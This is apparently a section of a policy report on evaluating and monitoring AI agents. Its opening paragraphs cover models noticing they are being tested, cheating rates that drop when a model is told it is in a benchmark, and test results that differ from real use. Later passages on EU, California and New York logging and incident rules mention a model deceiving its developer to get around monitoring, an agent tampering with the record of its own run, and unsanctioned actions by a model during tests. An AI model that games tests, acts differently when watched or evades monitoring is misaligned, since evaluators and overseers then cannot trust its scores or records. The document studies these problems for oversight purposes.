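Even if the record of a test is complete and read correctly, it can mislead an evaluator if the model behaves differently in real use. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that awareness of being tested rose in Chinese models from almost nothing to near the level of American models within a few months.

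A model can suspect it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the 43% figure does not show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

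peralice measured a large effect in one test environment that tempted models to cheat. Adding a line to say that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

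Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

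The two results may be compatible, because the line that peralice added also hinted at what the benchmark measured. If a model's guess about a test's purpose matters most, the test could make the model look safer or less safe than it is, so an evaluator can't correct the score by a fixed amount. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has begun to directly track the gap between test results and behavior in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with adversarial audits and monitoring during training and deployment. Measuring the gap requires records of real use, which raise the privacy problem that tests with invented customers avoid.

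## What laws, standards and evaluators require now

The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep records of real use for some AI systems, but not before December 2027. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its logging rules cover only high-risk systems, which are systems for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and safety components of the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as lifts. The rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026 and to Annex I systems from August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late.

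If a company puts a system into service before the relevant date, the rules apply only once the system's design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A bank could start using a credit-scoring agent in November 2027 and run it without the required logs until it changed the design significantly. But companies often replace the model inside an agent, and a regulator might count that as a significant change.

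Many of the agents in the studies of corrupt success would not fall under these rules. An agent that decides who qualifies for government benefits is high-risk, but one that changes airline bookings is not.

### Recording, keeping and examining logs

Article 12 concerns how a provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, builds that system. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, these events must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer, the organisation that uses it, monitor its operation.

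For most systems, the article lets the provider choose which events to log. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result.

Companies may mistake this short list for a general standard. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished company guide to the Act, lists nearly the same four items as the minimum requirement for every high-risk system. An insurer that recorded only these items would know that its agent had run for 50 minutes instead of 40 seconds, but not that the agent had skipped an identity check or uploaded a claim.

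Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. This minimum is much longer than the 30 days for which OpenAI keeps conversations searchable, but much shorter than the almost two years that The New York Times waited for its sample of conversations.

The words "under their control" also limit which records must be kept. Suppose a clinic uses a high-risk system that sends patients' letters to an outside vendor's redaction tool. The clinic has to keep its own record of the call, but it doesn't control the vendor's record of where the letters went. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The European Union's 2026 amendments added fines for breaking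 this rule. But the rule does not apply to suppliers of free, open-source tools, which include many of the packages and skills that agents install.

None of this requires anyone to read a log. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data about the system's performance "actively and systematically" for as long as the system is in use. This is a duty to examine evidence, but the article does not specify which faults to look for or how many runs to read. A provider that tracked only accuracy and complaints might comply without reading any runs.

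The original Act provided for a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The amendments replace it with guidance that includes a template. The Commission must adopt this guidance by 2 September 2027, three months before the first rules for high-risk systems apply. The European Union did not postpone Article 72 itself, but the article covers only high-risk systems, so it will have no practical effect until the rules that define those systems apply.

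The Commission's AI Office already supervises most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI systems in very large online platforms. It can inspect a company's premises, copy its records, and order it to retain all data needed to check compliance with the Act. Such an order would resemble the one in the ChatGPT case, except that the AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act. These powers could help after someone has raised a suspicion, but they do not require routine checks.

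Robots will come under separate rules because the amendments moved machinery out of the Act's main system. The Commission must write requirements for AI in machinery that reflect the Act's articles on logs, monitoring and incident reports. Those requirements must apply by August 2028.

### Energy figures and samples of runs

The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the law firm Steptoe confirms that the amendments did not defer them. Developers must document, among other things, details of a model's training and its known or estimated energy consumption. They give this document to the AI Office on request and need not publish it.

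Developers can also sign a voluntary EU code of practice to show that they comply. On its documentation form, they report the energy used in training and the computation the model needs for a benchmark task. The second figure could help an evaluator establish what normal use looks like. Neither figure measures a real run, so neither would have exposed the altered tool servers that made agents waste energy.

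The code's safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, comes closer to requiring evidence about runs. Signatories must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and these can be whole runs. They must also hand over any run that materially affected their view of the risk, and let independent evaluators see the model's written reasoning where it exists. Five samples are very few. If 5% of runs contain a violation, the probability that at least one of the five does is

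1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it would first need a reason to think the five were misleading.

Signatories must also report serious incidents. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and up to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, rights or property.

### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

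One type of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The incident counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An agent that tampered with the record of its own run might qualify, but one that gave a patient's details to the wrong clinic or ran up a $50,000 bill would not.

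New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Such rules help only after someone has noticed an incident, and neither state requires developers to keep or read logs of ordinary runs.

### Draft standards for logging

Article 12 is so general that much will depend on technical standards. A company that follows a standard the EU has formally adopted for the Act can presume it meets the matching legal requirement.

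Two standards deal with logging. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, contains requirements for logging events and a model for organising the information, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The European one, EN 18229-1, refers to the international standard. According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, the European draft covers, among other things, how to choose events, what deployers need for their monitoring, and what the instructions for use must contain. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one its enquiry stage, when national bodies comment, so neither was finished.

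Both standards link logging to the provider's risk management. This is sensible, because no single list of events would suit both a hiring tool and a medical device. But the log then covers only the risks that the provider thought of. For example, a provider that had never considered that the timing of an answer could reveal a diagnosis would have no reason to log the timing.

The standards also do not specify what an evaluator should measure in a test before release. OpenTelemetry's common names for such measurements remain a separate, voluntary project.

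### Official guidance

In the United States, the main guidance comes from the standards agency NIST and its AI centre, CAISI, and is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide that covers both language models and agents. In February, CAISI started a programme on standards for agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced AI Agent Standards Initiative*. The law firm Pillsbury reports that CAISI also asked the public how operators should audit agents' activity, trace their actions and respond to incidents. In August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presented another draft, on assessing the real-world effects of AI systems.

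*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a CAISI report from March, draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops with about 200 outside experts, plus staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants said they lacked trusted standards, and one said "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." They also had trouble collecting logs from systems spread over many machines, and could not see what outside suppliers' applications did with their data. Several mentioned the cost of thorough monitoring, and others worried about users' privacy. One asked how anyone could trust companies to monitor their own compliance "when there are many compliance failures".

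The report divides monitoring into six categories, including operations, security and compliance, but covers the four harms only thinly. Under security, the only specific difficulty it lists is detecting deceptive behaviour, which leaves out most leaks through tools and all leaks through traffic. It calls telemetry underused, but only telemetry about how people use AI systems. Rao and colleagues set out to record problems, not to propose requirements, so these gaps mostly reflect what practitioners were thinking about in 2025.

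The most specific official advice on logs is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies in nine countries and the EU. The guide advises that average scores are not enough. Evaluators should keep full logs of what the model received, what it produced and how it interacted with its environment, plus separate logs of any LLM judge. They should also record the model version, provider and settings, because the logs may be impossible to interpret later without them. The guide also recommends reading transcripts and checking automated transcript readers against human labels.

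It excludes agent evaluations from its scope, but notes that many of the same practices apply to them. It also recommends paying particular attention to runs that failed or produced odd outputs. This works well for finding refusals and faulty graders, but poorly for finding corrupt successes, which neither fail nor look odd. An evaluator who read only the failures in BABA-Bench would not have read any of the completed runs that broke a rule.

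### What evaluators and laboratories publish anyway

Some evaluators already do more than any of these rules require. Terminal-Bench and the UK AI Security Institute check logs before publishing scores, and the institute also published an account of its July incident.

Laboratories also report how their models behave during tests. Anthropic, for example, disclosed how many of the runs behind that incident included unsanctioned actions by its own model. A count of solved tasks would not have revealed those actions.

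No law described here requires developers to publish such a count or measure it in a standard way, so customers cannot expect comparable numbers from other companies. A developer that publishes one voluntarily could stop if a future model did badly.

### Which harms the rules would reveal

The table shows the closest legal rule for each of the four kinds of harm.

| Harm | Closest rule | Must anyone keep evidence of it? | Must anyone examine it? |
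|---|---|---|---|
| Broken procedure | AI Act, Articles 12, 19, 26 and 72, from December 2027 | Yes, for high-risk systems, if the step counts as a relevant event | Yes, but only in general terms |
| Forbidden effects of tools | The same articles, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027 | Partly | Partly |
| Excess cost and delay | Energy documentation for general-purpose models, in force | Only energy figures for the model | No |
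| Leakage through side channels | AI Act, Article 15, from December 2027 | No | No specific test |

**Broken procedure** has the best coverage. If a provider lists an identity check as a relevant event, its logs will show when an agent skipped it. A false statement to a customer is harder to find, because the Act does not require most high-risk systems to store the text of conversations. The regulations from which CXBench drew its rules also apply to a company that uses an agent, so a bank must still tell its customer about written confirmation. But that duty does not by itself require the bank to check that the agent gave the notice in each run.

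**Forbidden effects** may be missing from the logs the AI Act requires, because a log can include a call to a tool but not the connections the tool made. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, will require products to record and monitor relevant internal activity, including access to data, though users can opt out. The European Union confirmed in the 2026 amendments that high-risk systems that meet these rules also meet the corresponding security requirements of the AI Act. However, the product makes this record itself, and the maker of a counterfeit would leave the upload out of it.

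Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial companies in the EU to have ways of promptly detecting anomalous activity in their computer systems. A bank that watches its network this way could catch a redaction tool contacting an unknown server. Data protection law also requires organisations to report many leaks of personal data within 72 hours, but the period starts only when they become aware of the leak.

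These laws leave **excess cost** almost entirely to private parties. None of them limits the tokens, time or money an agent may spend on a run, or requires anyone to report the total. A bank, which has a duty to detect anomalies, might notice a severe slowdown but could miss an inflated bill. OWASP recommends limits on use, but its list is voluntary. The international network's guide discusses cost only as an expense for evaluators.

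**Side channels** have the weakest coverage. Article 15 will require high-risk systems to have measures against "confidentiality attacks" where appropriate. A regulator could argue that this covers inferring a patient's illness from encrypted traffic, or testing whether another customer's prompt is in a shared cache. But the article doesn't mention either case or prescribe a test for them. VDE's list of topics for the draft European standard doesn't include them either. Data protection law already requires appropriate security for personal data, which might support the same argument today. A hospital that streams answers one word at a time can still open its chat page to patients before anyone has recorded the traffic to see what it reveals.
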